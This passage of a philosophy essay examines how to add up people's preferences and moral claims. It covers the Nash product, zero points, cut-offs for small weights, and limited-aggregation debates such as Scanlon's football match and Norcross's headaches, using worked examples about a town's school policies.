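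This independence is a drawback when there is only one thing to give out. Suppose two children want the last place at a school, which would be worth 10 to one and 1 to the other, and each counts having no place as 0. If the first child gets it with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is 10p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is a half. The rule therefore leads to a coin toss, and would do so even if the place were worth a thousand times as much to the first child. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which favours the product for decisions that recur, suggests that such results partly explain why the product has received so little attention.

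The economist Yew-Kwang Ng raises a more serious objection in *Bentham or Nash?* (1981), where he argues that a barely perceptible change for someone very badly off could outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose a policy raises one person's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers four other people's from 100 to 85. The first change doubles the product and the other four together multiply it by about 0.52, so the product rises by 4 per cent. The effect is even stronger when a policy leaves anyone at exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever the policy does for everyone else.

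### When a choice affects who exists

The sum needs a zero point unless the same people appear in every total. Suppose a policy would lead to the birth of a new resident, Rosa, with a utility of 5. Adding her would raise the total by 5. But we could subtract 8 from all her utilities without changing any of her preferences, and then adding her would lower the total by 3.

Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, uses this point against the view that we should maximise everyone's total desire satisfaction. On that view, adding a person is good if their satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative, so there must be a fact about where zero is. Preferences can't determine where zero is, because they only compare one option with another. Pruss concludes that the view works only if desires are something more than preferences.

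He adds that a utilitarian can't tell from preferences which of two people wants something more, which is the problem of the missing unit again. He suspects the answer would have to come from how intensely each person feels the desire, and he doubts that we can measure that intensity numerically.

A defender could try to get the zero from Rosa's preferences by asking which lives she would find exactly as good as never having existed. But her answer may not show how good her life is for her. She might be miserable and still be glad to exist because her children need her.

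Other theories build in a zero from the start. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, defends a theory whose basic form is

welfare at a time = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

A person is at zero if the two totals are equal, or if she has no desires at all. This definition can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a man's other desires leave him at −6, and he also wants, with an intensity of 10, to be badly off, meaning below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, his welfare is −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Skow's solution is to let desires be satisfied to a degree. For example, if a welfare of −3 satisfies this desire to degree 0.3, the desire contributes 3, which brings his welfare to −3, the level we assumed.

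That removes the contradiction, but the position of the zero still depends on how we count desires. Dan dislikes obedience, and we saw that giving obedience −20 points is equivalent to giving independence 20, apart from a shift in his zero point. In a town halfway between complete obedience and complete independence, he scores −10 by one description and 10 by the other. This made no difference when Dan was in every total, but now it determines whether adding him makes the total better or worse. Skow's formula avoids the choice by counting the frustration of a desire as exactly as bad as its satisfaction is good. But the zero then depends on which desires we list. If we list Rosa's wish not to be tortured with an intensity of 1,000, she will be far above zero on almost any ordinary day, however dull or lonely.

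### Exactly zero, or too weak to change a choice

Even if we knew where to put everyone's zero point, we still wouldn't know how small a weight on a value must be before we treat the desire as absent. The least arbitrary cut-off is exactly zero, because any other weight can at least break a tie, and because it leaves no borderline cases. But this cut-off excludes very little, since even a weight of a millionth of a point, which no survey could distinguish from zero, would count as caring about a value.

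We could instead treat a weight as zero if removing it would never change what the person chooses. Chloe would rank the three school policies in the same order without her 1 point for freedom, and so would Ben without his 5 points for loyalty, so this test would count both weights as zero. But it would also count Ana's 40 points for fairness as zero, while keeping Chloe's 9. Without the 40 points, Ana's scores become 54 for parental choice, 18 for the lottery and 12 for long ties, which leaves her ranking the same. Without the 9 points, Chloe switches from preferring the lottery to preferring parental choice, by 18.9 to 18.3.

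The test fails because its result depends on which options we offer. If we also offer gambles, Ana's concern for fairness shows. She finds the lottery as good as a gamble with a five in seven chance of parental choice and a two in seven chance of long ties. Without the 40 points for fairness, a one in seven chance of parental choice would be enough to match the lottery. But if we allow every possible option, some pair will differ only in the priority being tested, so any weight above zero can change a choice, and the test becomes the same as a cut-off at exactly zero.

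A weight can also change the group's choices without changing those of the person who holds it. If we remove only Ben's 5 points for loyalty, parental choice overtakes long ties in the town's total, but Ben's own ranking stays the same.

### Too small to notice

Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person can detect with a given probability, usually 75 per cent. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using such differences as a unit of pleasure. He wrote, "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." *Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) and *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) later derived utilitarian sums from the same idea.

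Argenziano and Gilboa borrow a model from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, or tell one grain from two, or two from three. If being indifferent between each cup and the next meant being indifferent between the first and the last, nobody would care how much sugar was in their coffee. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only if

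U(x) − U(y) > δ

where δ is her threshold. Multiplying U and δ by the same number leaves all her choices unchanged, so we can set everyone's threshold at 1 and count utility in noticeable steps. This seems to give us what ordinary preferences couldn't, a unit that we can find from people's choices alone.

Argenziano and Gilboa add one condition to turn the unit into a sum. If a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it exactly when she does, and should be indifferent if she can't tell the difference. If society also has a threshold of 1, it gains a step whenever one person gains a step and everyone else's goods stay the same, whoever that person is and however well off the others are. So when people's utilities differ by whole steps, society's utility is the total number of steps across everyone.

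The method gives sensible results in everyday cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between his car and the shops, while other drivers hardly notice them, so he should get the nearest parking space. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice an extra dollar.

Moral priorities fit the method less well. Ng points out that the condition is compelling only if people care only about their own private goods. Ana's objection to the lottery concerns other people's children. If one of them gets a different school, Ana's utility may change even though her own goods stay the same. Ng suggests holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods. The sum then follows as before, but people's choices about their own goods no longer give us all the information we need.

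Counting noticeable steps also gives more influence to people who notice smaller differences. Suppose Ana can notice a difference of 2 points between policies, and Ben can notice only a difference of 4. Ana prefers parental choice to the lottery by 12 points, or 6 steps. Ben prefers the lottery by 21 points, but that is only 5.25 steps, so Ana's preference wins. Edgeworth accepted such inequalities. He thought that people differ in their capacity for pleasure and used this to defend privileges of birth and sex. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he expected people to accept utilitarian settlements even against their own interests, because evolution had made them altruistic.

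Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a milder case, in which a wine expert and a novice share a fine bottle and a plain one. The expert gets the fine wine because he notices a big difference between the two. Argenziano and Gilboa think this seems unfair because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, but only by drinking some. In their two-period model, it can be worth giving the novice some of the fine wine at first so that both people can enjoy it later. Similarly, a town might teach residents about school admissions before measuring how finely they can distinguish between policies. Teaching wouldn't help someone who cares deeply about the outcome but can't learn to make finer distinctions.

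We could use noticeable differences to set a cut-off by treating a value as absent if the person couldn't notice even the largest possible change in it. If Chloe can't notice differences below 2 points, she lacks a desire for freedom but not for fairness. This cut-off is less arbitrary than a round number like 10 because it rests on a psychological fact. But the 75 per cent requirement is a convention. If we required people to be right only 60 per cent of the time, the threshold would be lower, and Chloe might count as caring about freedom. As the required probability falls towards 50 per cent, which is pure guessing, we would expect the threshold to fall towards zero.

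The convention sets a precise line, but perception doesn't change sharply there. Ng's coffee drinker can't tell 2 spoons of sugar from 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, but can tell 2 from 1.8. We therefore can't sort amounts of sugar into groups that taste the same to him. The threshold may also depend on how much is already there. Weber's law, which Argenziano and Gilboa discuss in another paper, implies that noticeable differences are constant only on a logarithmic scale. A person who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. If people perceive freedom in the same way, a gain that is obvious under a dictatorship could go unnoticed in a free society.

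### Too small to measure or to mention

A cut-off based on measurement error depends more on the survey than on the person. Suppose a survey puts Ben's weight on loyalty at 5 with a standard error of 4. By the usual 95 per cent standard, his real weight could be anywhere from about −3 to 13, so we can't rule out zero, but it would be odd to say that he has no desire for loyalty. If we asked him enough further questions to halve the error, the range would shrink to about 1 to 9, and he would seem to have acquired a desire because we asked more questions.

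It is also a poor guide to what a group wants. If we measure 1,000 people's weights with the same error, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is only about 0.13. An average of 5 would be very strong evidence that the group cares about loyalty, even if we couldn't be sure that any single member does. Setting every member's weight to zero would discard this evidence.

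A cut-off is easier to justify if the errors all go in the same direction. People may give a few points to everything on a list because it seems rude to give none. We could check this by adding a value that nobody is likely to care about. If it also gets 5 points, we should subtract about 5 from all the other weights, including the large ones, instead of deleting only the small ones.

Some weights may be real and measurable but too small to be worth mentioning. Schroeder (2007) discusses such cases in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, which defends the theory that all our reasons for action come from our desires. Critics object that this theory gives people absurd reasons. For example, a woman who wants to recreate a magazine photograph on Mars would have a reason to build a spacecraft in her garden. Schroeder accepts that she has this reason but thinks it may be very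 weak. We are inclined to deny that she has any reason because telling people they have a reason to do something usually implies that the reason deserves their attention.

He tests this explanation by claiming that you have a reason to eat your car. The claim sounds false, but it sounds a little less mad when he adds that the car contains your recommended daily amount of iron, and still less mad when he says that this is about as poor as reasons get. If the claim were false, it would be hard to see why admitting that the reason is weak makes it more believable.

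Even a tiny reason can matter when the other reasons are balanced. Schroeder imagines someone who wants to get home by six and can choose between two equally pretty roads. One road gives a 1 per cent chance of arriving in time and the other gives none. That chance is a reason to prefer the first road, although it would be silly to mention it if a third road guaranteed arrival by six and scenery didn't matter.

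Schroeder's argument suggests a cut-off for which pros and cons we mention, not for what people want. A complete list of the pros and cons of an action might be infinitely long, so we mention only those near the top. Where we stop can reasonably depend on how much time we have and what is at stake. The cut-off can also be vague, since an item just below it is still on the list.

Schroeder's weak reasons aren't quite the same as weak desires, because he denies that a reason's weight is always proportional to the strength of the desire behind it. The woman may want her photograph on Mars more than anything else and still have only a poor reason to build the spacecraft. Chloe's 1 point for freedom, by contrast, measures how much she cares. If we want to add up what people care about, we can use his argument for keeping small items on the list, but not his weights.

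### Cutting before adding, or after

Argenziano and Gilboa describe a scheme that shows what can happen if we ignore small losses. In a country of a million people, everybody else gives one person a cent, so she receives $9,999.99 and nobody notices the loss. If unnoticed losses count as zero, this is an improvement, and so is repeating it for each other person in turn. But once everyone has had a turn, each person has paid and received $9,999.99, so nobody has gained anything overall.

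Argenziano and Gilboa's condition doesn't justify any of these steps, because it applies only when everyone else's goods stay the same. Ng's 1975 proof relies on the condition that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the reverse. Argenziano and Gilboa criticise this because it would allow one person to take an unnoticed cent from another. Ng replies that his condition doesn't justify the scheme for a million people, since only one of them notices a gain. He thinks that a transfer between two people is desirable if it has no other bad effects, and that it would also increase Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum.

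The order in which we cut and add matters just as much for priorities. Suppose 1,000 residents each give 5 points to having a park, and 40 others each give all 100 of their points to having a theatre. The town can build only one, and the 1,000 residents' other points don't bear on the choice. With a cut-off of 10, the totals are:

| | Park | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Delete each person's weights below 10, then add | 0 | 4,000 |
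| Add, then delete totals below 10 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

If we apply the cut-off before adding, the theatre wins, and even one person who gives the theatre 10 points would outweigh a million who give the park 9. There may be moral reasons to disregard small claims when much larger ones oppose them, but a fixed cut-off deletes small weights even when nothing opposes them. If the 40 theatre lovers moved away, the remaining residents would all prefer the park to an empty lot, but the council would be indifferent, which violates the Pareto condition.

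Applying the cut-off after adding up the points avoids this problem here, but a cut-off of 10 has almost no effect on a total in the thousands. If we instead require an average of 10 points per resident, neither project qualifies, because the park averages 4.8 and the theatre 3.8. The council would then have no reason to build either, although every resident wants one of them.

Cutting first makes errors accumulate, because a cut-off always moves small positive weights down to zero. A defender might compare this to the way we ignore small amounts all the time, but rounding tax returns to the nearest whole amount, an example Argenziano and Gilboa mention, raises some returns and lowers others, so most of the errors cancel. Making the cut-off gradual doesn't help much. If we subtract 10 from every weight and count only what is left, nobody's influence jumps as her weight passes 10, but the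 theatre still wins by 3,600 to nothing.

### Splitting one value into two

Suppose Tara gives 12 points to a clean environment. With a cut-off of 10, this counts as one of her values. If the survey lists clean air and clean water separately, she might give 6 points to each, and then neither counts. She wants the same things as before, but the measure no longer includes her concern for the environment.

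Suppose 1,000 residents each give the environment 12 points. If the list splits it into two values with weights of 6, and both fall below the cut-off, the environment's total drops from 12,000 points to zero. Whoever writes the list could therefore remove a value they dislike by splitting it, or lift one above the cut-off by merging it with another. Without a cut-off, the two weights of 6 still add up to 12, so splitting makes no difference as long as the policies achieve both parts to the same degree as the original value.

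Lowering the cut-off as the list gets longer doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose we set it at half the average weight. On a list of ten values, the average is 10 and the cut-off is 5, so Tara's 12 points for the environment count. If we split the environment into two values worth 6 points each, the cut-off falls to about 4.5, and both still count. But if we split it into three values worth 4 points each, the cut-off falls only to about 4.2, and none of them counts. A cut-off at exactly zero doesn't have this problem, since nobody can divide 12 points into parts that are all zero.

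### Leaving small weights small

The simplest alternative is to have no cut-off and let a weight of 1 count as 1. The park then gets its 5,000 points, Tara's concern for the environment counts the same under either description, and a rise in someone's weight from 9.9 to 10 adds only a tenth of a point to the total. We also don't need a cut-off to describe what people have in common, because the overlap measure counts a small shared concern as a small overlap.

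This approach requires more work, because small weights can add up to a lot even for one person. If each weight on someone's list is half the one before, everything after the tenth item makes up only about a thousandth of the total, and we can safely ignore it. But if someone gives 50 of 100 points to one value and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, each of those gets only 0.05 points, and ignoring them all would leave out half of what that person cares about.

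We can still leave small weights out of a calculation without pretending that they are zero. A policy achieves each value to a degree from 0 to 1, so if the values we leave out have 15 points between them, they can change the gap between two policies by at most 15. We can therefore stop if one policy is 20 points ahead on the values we have counted, but we have to keep going down the list if it is only 12 points ahead. If we leave out 5 points for each of 1,000 people, we can stop only when the lead is more than 5,000.

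## May weak claims be ignored even when there are very many of them?

A person with a mild headache wants it to stop, and any sensible cut-off for whether a desire is present would count hers. We can still ask whether her headache should affect our decision when someone else will die without our help, and whether it would matter if a billion other people had headaches too. Philosophers discuss this question in terms of claims, where a person has a claim on us if we could make her life go better, and the claim is stronger the more she would gain. Unlike a weight that we delete for being below a cut-off, a claim that we set aside in one decision can count in full in the next. For example, the headaches would be a good reason to act if nobody's life were in danger.

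### Headaches and a football match

Under full aggregation, we add up the claims on each side and satisfy the side with the larger total, however weak the individual claims are. Suppose a vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless we kill one innocent person. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes should accept that, for some finite number of headaches, the killing is permissible.

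The killing may be part of what shocks us, so he adds a case without any killing. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town. While hurrying to catch the only train that will get him there in time, he passes a baby drowning in a pond. It seems just as wrong for Fred to walk on, however many people are waiting for the cure.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example on the other side in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching, and the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

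On Scanlon's theory, we must be able to justify the principles we act on to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. The viewers can't combine their objections, because nobody suffers the combined loss. But this makes it hard to explain why we should save two lives instead of one, since each of the three people has the same objection to dying. Scanlon had an answer, but *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his later admission that aggregation was the part of his book that satisfied him least. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025), he writes that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability may have been a mistake.

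### Setting a claim aside

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden even if one other person dies as a result. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements.

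Most versions compare claims with each other. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) traces this approach through Scanlon, Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve. Kamm holds that some gains are too small to consider when others have much more at stake. Voorhoeve turns this idea into a procedure. For each claim, we find the strongest claim that competes with it, meaning that we can't satisfy both, and we set the first claim aside if it is too weak by comparison. Then we add up the strength of the remaining claims and satisfy the group with the largest total. A claim's strength depends on how much the person would gain and how badly off she would otherwise be.

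Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, defends the comparison by arguing that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest claim against it. We might sympathise with someone who saved her own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not with someone who let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

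Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed threshold instead, in what they call the Threshold Approach. A claim is above the threshold if it concerns something that human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as friendship, knowledge and play. Claims to avoid death, paralysis or the loss of a finger are above it, while claims to avoid liver spots, hangovers or broken fingernails are below it. We add together all the claims above the threshold, and no number of claims below it can outweigh one above it.

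### One emergency under three rules

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, discusses a choice between saving one person from premature death (A), 100 people from serious injury (B) and a million people from headaches (C). If a headache has a strength of 1, a serious injury 500 and a death 20,000, the totals are 20,000 for A, 50,000 for B and 1,000,000 for C.

For the relative rule, suppose a claim counts if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Injuries then count against a death, and headaches count against injuries, but headaches don't count against a death. For the fixed threshold, suppose injuries are above it and headaches below. The three rules lead to these choices:

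| We can choose between | Full aggregation | Relative rule | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B |
| B and C | C | C | B |
| A and C | C | A | A |
| A, B and C | C | B | B |

Only the relative rule produces a cycle when we compare the options two at a time, with B beating A, C beating B, and A beating C. When all three options are open, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest claim under any other option, so the headaches are too weak next to the dying person's claim to count, and B wins. But if we can then no longer reach the dying person, the headaches count again and we should switch from B to C, although we weren't going to save that person.

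Voorhoeve and Kamm defend the switch by appealing to respect. While the dying person can still be saved, curing headaches instead would be disrespectful to them, but preventing serious injuries instead would not. Mann thinks a headache can be a reason to choose C over B without being a reason to choose C over A, so she needs a further rule for cases where every option loses to another. In *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, van Gils (2019) concludes that relative rules work only when there are at most two competing groups. He advises Scanlon's followers to give up the verdict about the football match to get a theory they can apply more widely.

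### From headaches to deaths in small steps

Norcross's main argument compares a series of increasingly serious harms. One person's mild ankle sprain is worse than one person's headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Likewise, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, enough cases of which are worse than one death. If, at each step, enough cases of the milder harm are worse than any given number of cases of the more serious one, and "worse than" is transitive (if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z), then enough headaches are worse than a death.

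If we break the chain at the top by saying that a death is worse than any number of mutilations, then, as Norcross points out, one person's death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Liao and Lim break it much lower down, between the last injury that affects basic health and the first that doesn't. Defenders of the relative rule can accept every step and still reject the conclusion, as in the cycle above.

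Circular rankings are more reasonable for claims about what we ought to choose than for claims about which outcome is worse. Tomlin shows that even a utilitarian's choices can be circular. Suppose we have a prize to give, and other people would be happiest if Ann got it, less happy if Bill did, and least happy if Cara did. We should then choose Ann over Bill and Bill over Cara. But Cara would be so upset about losing to Ann in particular that we should choose Cara over Ann. Nothing is wrong with this, because "Cara loses to Ann" and "Cara loses to Bill" are different outcomes. It is much harder to see how three fixed outcomes could each be worse than one of the others.

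Derek Parfit had a different objection, which *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. Suppose we think it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each. Now suppose we face this choice once for each member of a community of 1,000,001 people. If we always choose the year, everyone gains a year. If we always choose the minutes, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. By ignoring the minutes each time, we deprive every person of almost a year of life.

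A defender of limited aggregation can reply that when we expect to face a choice repeatedly, we should compare whole policies. Each person then has a claim to 1.9 years under one policy and to one year under the other, and no claim is trivial. This seems right, but hospitals and governments make similar choices every day, so limited aggregation would rarely justify ignoring small benefits on the ground that each one is small.

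### Adding people to a group

Tomlin found that relative rules can go wrong even with only two groups, if the claims within a group differ in strength. Let a mild impairment have strength 1, a severe impairment 9 and a death 89.5. Suppose mild impairments count against severe ones, and severe ones count against death, but mild ones don't count against death.

We can save one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment. The ten have the larger total claim, 90 to 89.5. Now we add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's group and a billion such people to the other group. The one extra claim competes only with claims against mild and severe impairment, so it counts and raises the total for the dying person's group to 90.5. The billion claims compete with a claim against death, so none of them counts. We should now save the dying person's group and let a billion and ten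 people become impaired.

We could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation, including claims in the same group, but an example from Tomlin counts against this rule. A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment instead of ten who face severe impairment, because the claims of the 100 total 100 and those of the ten total 90. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. This should be one more reason to hurry to them. But under the rule, the 100 mild claims no longer count, because they are too weak compared with a death. That leaves only the dying person's claim of 89.5 against the ten's total of 90, so the crew must turn the boat around.

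The appeal to respect doesn't help here, since it can't be respectful to abandon someone because he is dying. Mann defends the relative rule in *The relevance view*. According to Liao and Lim, she argues that the usual principles of consistent choice don't apply to such cases. But the lifeboat crew's new orders seem absurd whether or not those principles apply.

A fixed threshold avoids both reversals, because whether a claim counts depends only on the claim itself. The difficulty is how to treat claims below the threshold. Liao and Lim prefer the view that we may satisfy them but never have to. On this view, if we could effortlessly cure ten people's liver spots, we would do nothing wrong by curing five different people instead, or nobody.

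Requiring us to help the ten causes trouble when each side also includes someone whose life we could save. If we must still choose the side with the extra liver spots, the person on the other side loses all chance of rescue because of other people's minor complaints. Kamm objects to letting a stranger's sore throat determine who lives in a similar case. If the extra liver spots no longer determine which side we must help, adding equal claims to both sides has changed what we ought to do.

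### Small chances of death

In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross replaces his long chain with two steps involving risk. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them will probably die. The second is that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day, since people take similar risks when they drive to a pharmacy for aspirin. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

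The philosopher Michael Otsuka has used Kamm's principle in a way that would block the first step. If a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person only a tiny claim, five million such claims can't outweigh one person's certain death. But if we save that one person and the risks are independent, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least two of the five million will die, though we can't identify them in advance.

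We could reject the second step instead and spare people the risk, even though this means they all get headaches. But if each of them would rather take the risk, this overrides a unanimous preference and so violates the Pareto condition. Both replies are hard to accept, and I think this is Norcross's best argument because it doesn't rely on a long series of comparisons between different injuries.

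Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Drivers accept some risk for faster journeys, but Norcross points out that the dead also include children and people who breathe the extra pollution. A defender of limited aggregation might say that faster roads improve almost everyone's prospects when nobody knows who will die. If so, it matters a great deal whether we judge claims before or after we know who the victims are.

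### Nearly equal claims

Suppose a one-inch cut is just above Liao and Lim's threshold and a 0.9-inch cut of the same depth is just below it. On their view, we should prevent a single one-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts. Because we add up harms above the threshold, we should also let someone die to prevent enough one-inch cuts. A tenth of an inch therefore determines whether enough cuts can together outweigh a death or can't outweigh even one slightly longer cut.

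Liao and Lim reply that such cuts only look similar. If the longer cut is above the threshold, it must threaten basic health in a way that the shorter one doesn't, perhaps by damaging a muscle or causing a dangerous infection. This is plausible for some injuries but less so for others. Mobility, for example, ranges from being unable to move to being able to dunk a basketball, and there may be no point at which losing slightly more of it makes a great difference to someone's life.

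They also allow for a fuzzy threshold. Cuts shorter than half an inch might be clearly below it and cuts longer than an inch and a half clearly above it, with no definite answer in between. We would no longer have to choose one cut over a million almost identical ones, but we would also have no guidance about those cuts.

Relative rules need a line too. If a headache lasting ten seconds doesn't count against one lasting a lifetime, some longer headache must be the first that does. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight might fall gradually as the strongest claim against it grows, and reach zero only when the gap is large enough. This makes the line less troubling. If a claim just on the near side has a thousandth of its usual weight, it takes a thousand times as many people to outweigh the stronger claim. Closer to the line, the number needed grows without limit and eventually exceeds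 the number of people there are. In any real population, then, claims close enough to the line can't outweigh the stronger claim, just as claims beyond it can't.

### Harms too small to feel

Setting weak claims aside is most dangerous when many people each do a little harm to the same victims. The New Statesman retells a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a thousand torturers each turn one victim's dial up a thousand steps, from mild pain to agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's dial up by a single step, too small for anyone to feel. After all thousand have pressed, the victims are in the same agony as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

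In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) raises the same problem about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which may have slightly harmed many people who never noticed.

Parfit at first thought that we sometimes have to condemn such acts by looking at what the group does together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he took this back and wrote that we never need to appeal to joint effects, since we can count each torturer's own contribution instead. If a torturer adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, he does as much harm in total as he did when he tortured one person alone.

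This calculation works only if pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Norcross gives a good reason to think it can when he discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to a similar machine. The man isn't screaming at setting 0 but is at setting 1,000. If no single step made any difference to him, he would be as comfortable at the end as at the start.

The calculation also relies on full aggregation. Suppose each torturer will lose a finger if he refuses to press the button. Each victim's claim against him is so small compared with the loss of a finger that limited aggregation lets him ignore all thousand claims. The other torturers are permitted to do the same, and if they all do, the thousand victims end up in agony. To avoid this result, we have to compare the loss of a finger with everything that the torturers together do to a victim. The idea that Parfit gave up is therefore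 more necessary for supporters of limited aggregation than it was for him.

### Do benefits to different people add up at all?

Wu argues in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* that limited aggregation is an unstable compromise. Suppose a show starts a few minutes late for a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros), and nobody gains from the delay. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about huge numbers are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust the intuition that we ought to delay an opera to help a stagehand who has collapsed. If it matters little, then harms to different people don't add up even when there is no competing claim. Wu finds it baffling to say that how much the delay matters depends on what the alternative was.

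Liao and Lim can reply that their view concerns what we ought to do, and that they take no position on which outcomes are better. Many people think that five deaths are worse than one but that we still may not kill one person to save five. Similarly, the delay might be terrible in total, and we might still owe it to the stagehand to help. But this reply requires us to explain why we can trust our intuitions about duties when we can't trust them about the size of the harm.

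Wu prefers not to add different people's benefits and harms at all, and compares them to curiosity. One child can be much more curious than another, but it makes little sense to ask whether two mildly curious people are together as curious as the very curious young Kurt Gödel. The resulting theory has three principles: different people's benefits and harms never add up, one person's interests can answer only one other person's complaint, and we should choose the option against which the strongest remaining complaint is weakest.

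Suppose a town can build a playground near one child or near two others who would each enjoy it just as much. If it builds near the one, her interests can offset the complaint of either of the other two, but not both. If it builds near the two, the interests of either can offset her complaint, so no complaint remains. The theory therefore favors the larger group without adding up their claims. It also requires us to help the stagehand, because each member of the audience has only a slight complaint about the delay.

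Wu's theory also covers unequal benefits. Suppose we can give either $1,000 to Alice or $900 each to Bob and Carol. If Alice gets the money, either Bob or Carol has an unanswered complaint worth $900. If Bob and Carol get it, one person's $900 gain answers all but $100 of Alice's complaint. So we should help Bob and Carol.

Wu relies on intuition to judge how strong a complaint remains after a partial answer. If we subtract instead, as the $100 example suggests, the theory has an unattractive result. Suppose the choice is between $1,000 for Alice and $400 for each of a million other people. Paying Alice leaves complaints of at most $400, while paying the others leaves her with a complaint of $600, so we should pay Alice. For the same reason, we would have to save one life rather than prevent any number of injuries less than half as bad as death. Once there are two people on the other side,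 adding more never makes a difference. The theory is simpler than limited aggregation, but it conflicts with one of the judgements that made limited aggregation attractive.

### Moral priorities are not claims to be helped

The first condition of Voorhoeve's rule is that a person has a claim only if her own well-being is at stake. Ana has no children, so she may have no claim in the dispute over school places. If we count her moral judgement anyway, we need a different reason for ever setting it aside.

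The usual reason for setting weak claims aside is respect for the person who stands to lose most, but this doesn't apply well to moral priorities. Jones needs rescuing whether or not he is reasonable, while a resident may have an overwhelming priority because she is a fanatic. If we ignored mild preferences whenever they opposed a very strong one, she could override thousands of moderate neighbours by caring much more than they do. She would also lose far less than Jones if the vote went against her.

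The problems with consistency do carry over, because they depend on the form of the rule and not on what the numbers measure. Suppose 100 residents prefer the lottery to parental choice by 2 points each, and ten prefer parental choice by 15 points each. The lottery wins by 200 to 150. Now suppose we count only preferences at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one in town. The 2-point preferences still count, since a tenth of 15 is 1.5. Then someone moves in who prefers the lottery by 60 points. The threshold rises to 6, the 2-point preferences no longer count, and parental choice wins by 150 to 60. Her support has made the lottery lose, which could not happen if we simply added up all the preferences.

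People can also hold limited aggregation as a moral view. Ben may think that the town should save one life before curing any number of headaches. His ranking of policies would then already reflect this, and we could include it in the total without ignoring anybody. But if the total gives his view only a finite weight, enough residents who disagree with him could outvote him in favour of curing the headaches.

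## Whose values should be counted, and does counting them show what is good?

If enough residents disagree with Ben about the headaches, he may ask why the council counted some of those residents' priorities at all. Suppose a councillor tells him that nearly everyone cares about fairness, happiness and freedom, so adding up people's priorities shows that these things are good. Ben points to Victor, who doesn't care about any of them. The councillor answers that Victor is a sociopath, so his priorities don't belong in the total.

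If she leaves Victor out only because he has the wrong priorities, she decided what was good before she added up anyone's priorities. Her reasoning resembles the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a general claim by refusing to count any counterexample.

She could leave the decision to psychiatrists, but they diagnose people like Victor partly by their lack of concern for others, so she would still be relying on the same judgement. Counting all humans and nobody else would include Victor again, but she would need a reason to ignore intelligent aliens if they landed. If she agreed to count them only after checking that they were fair and sympathetic, she would again be assuming that fairness and sympathy matter.

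When there are few people like Victor, excluding them hardly changes the result. If 99 residents give fairness 40 points each and Victor gives it none, the average is 39.6 with him and 40 without him. The circularity matters when we want to exclude many people, or when we offer the total as proof that fairness is good.

### Excluding people who are unfair

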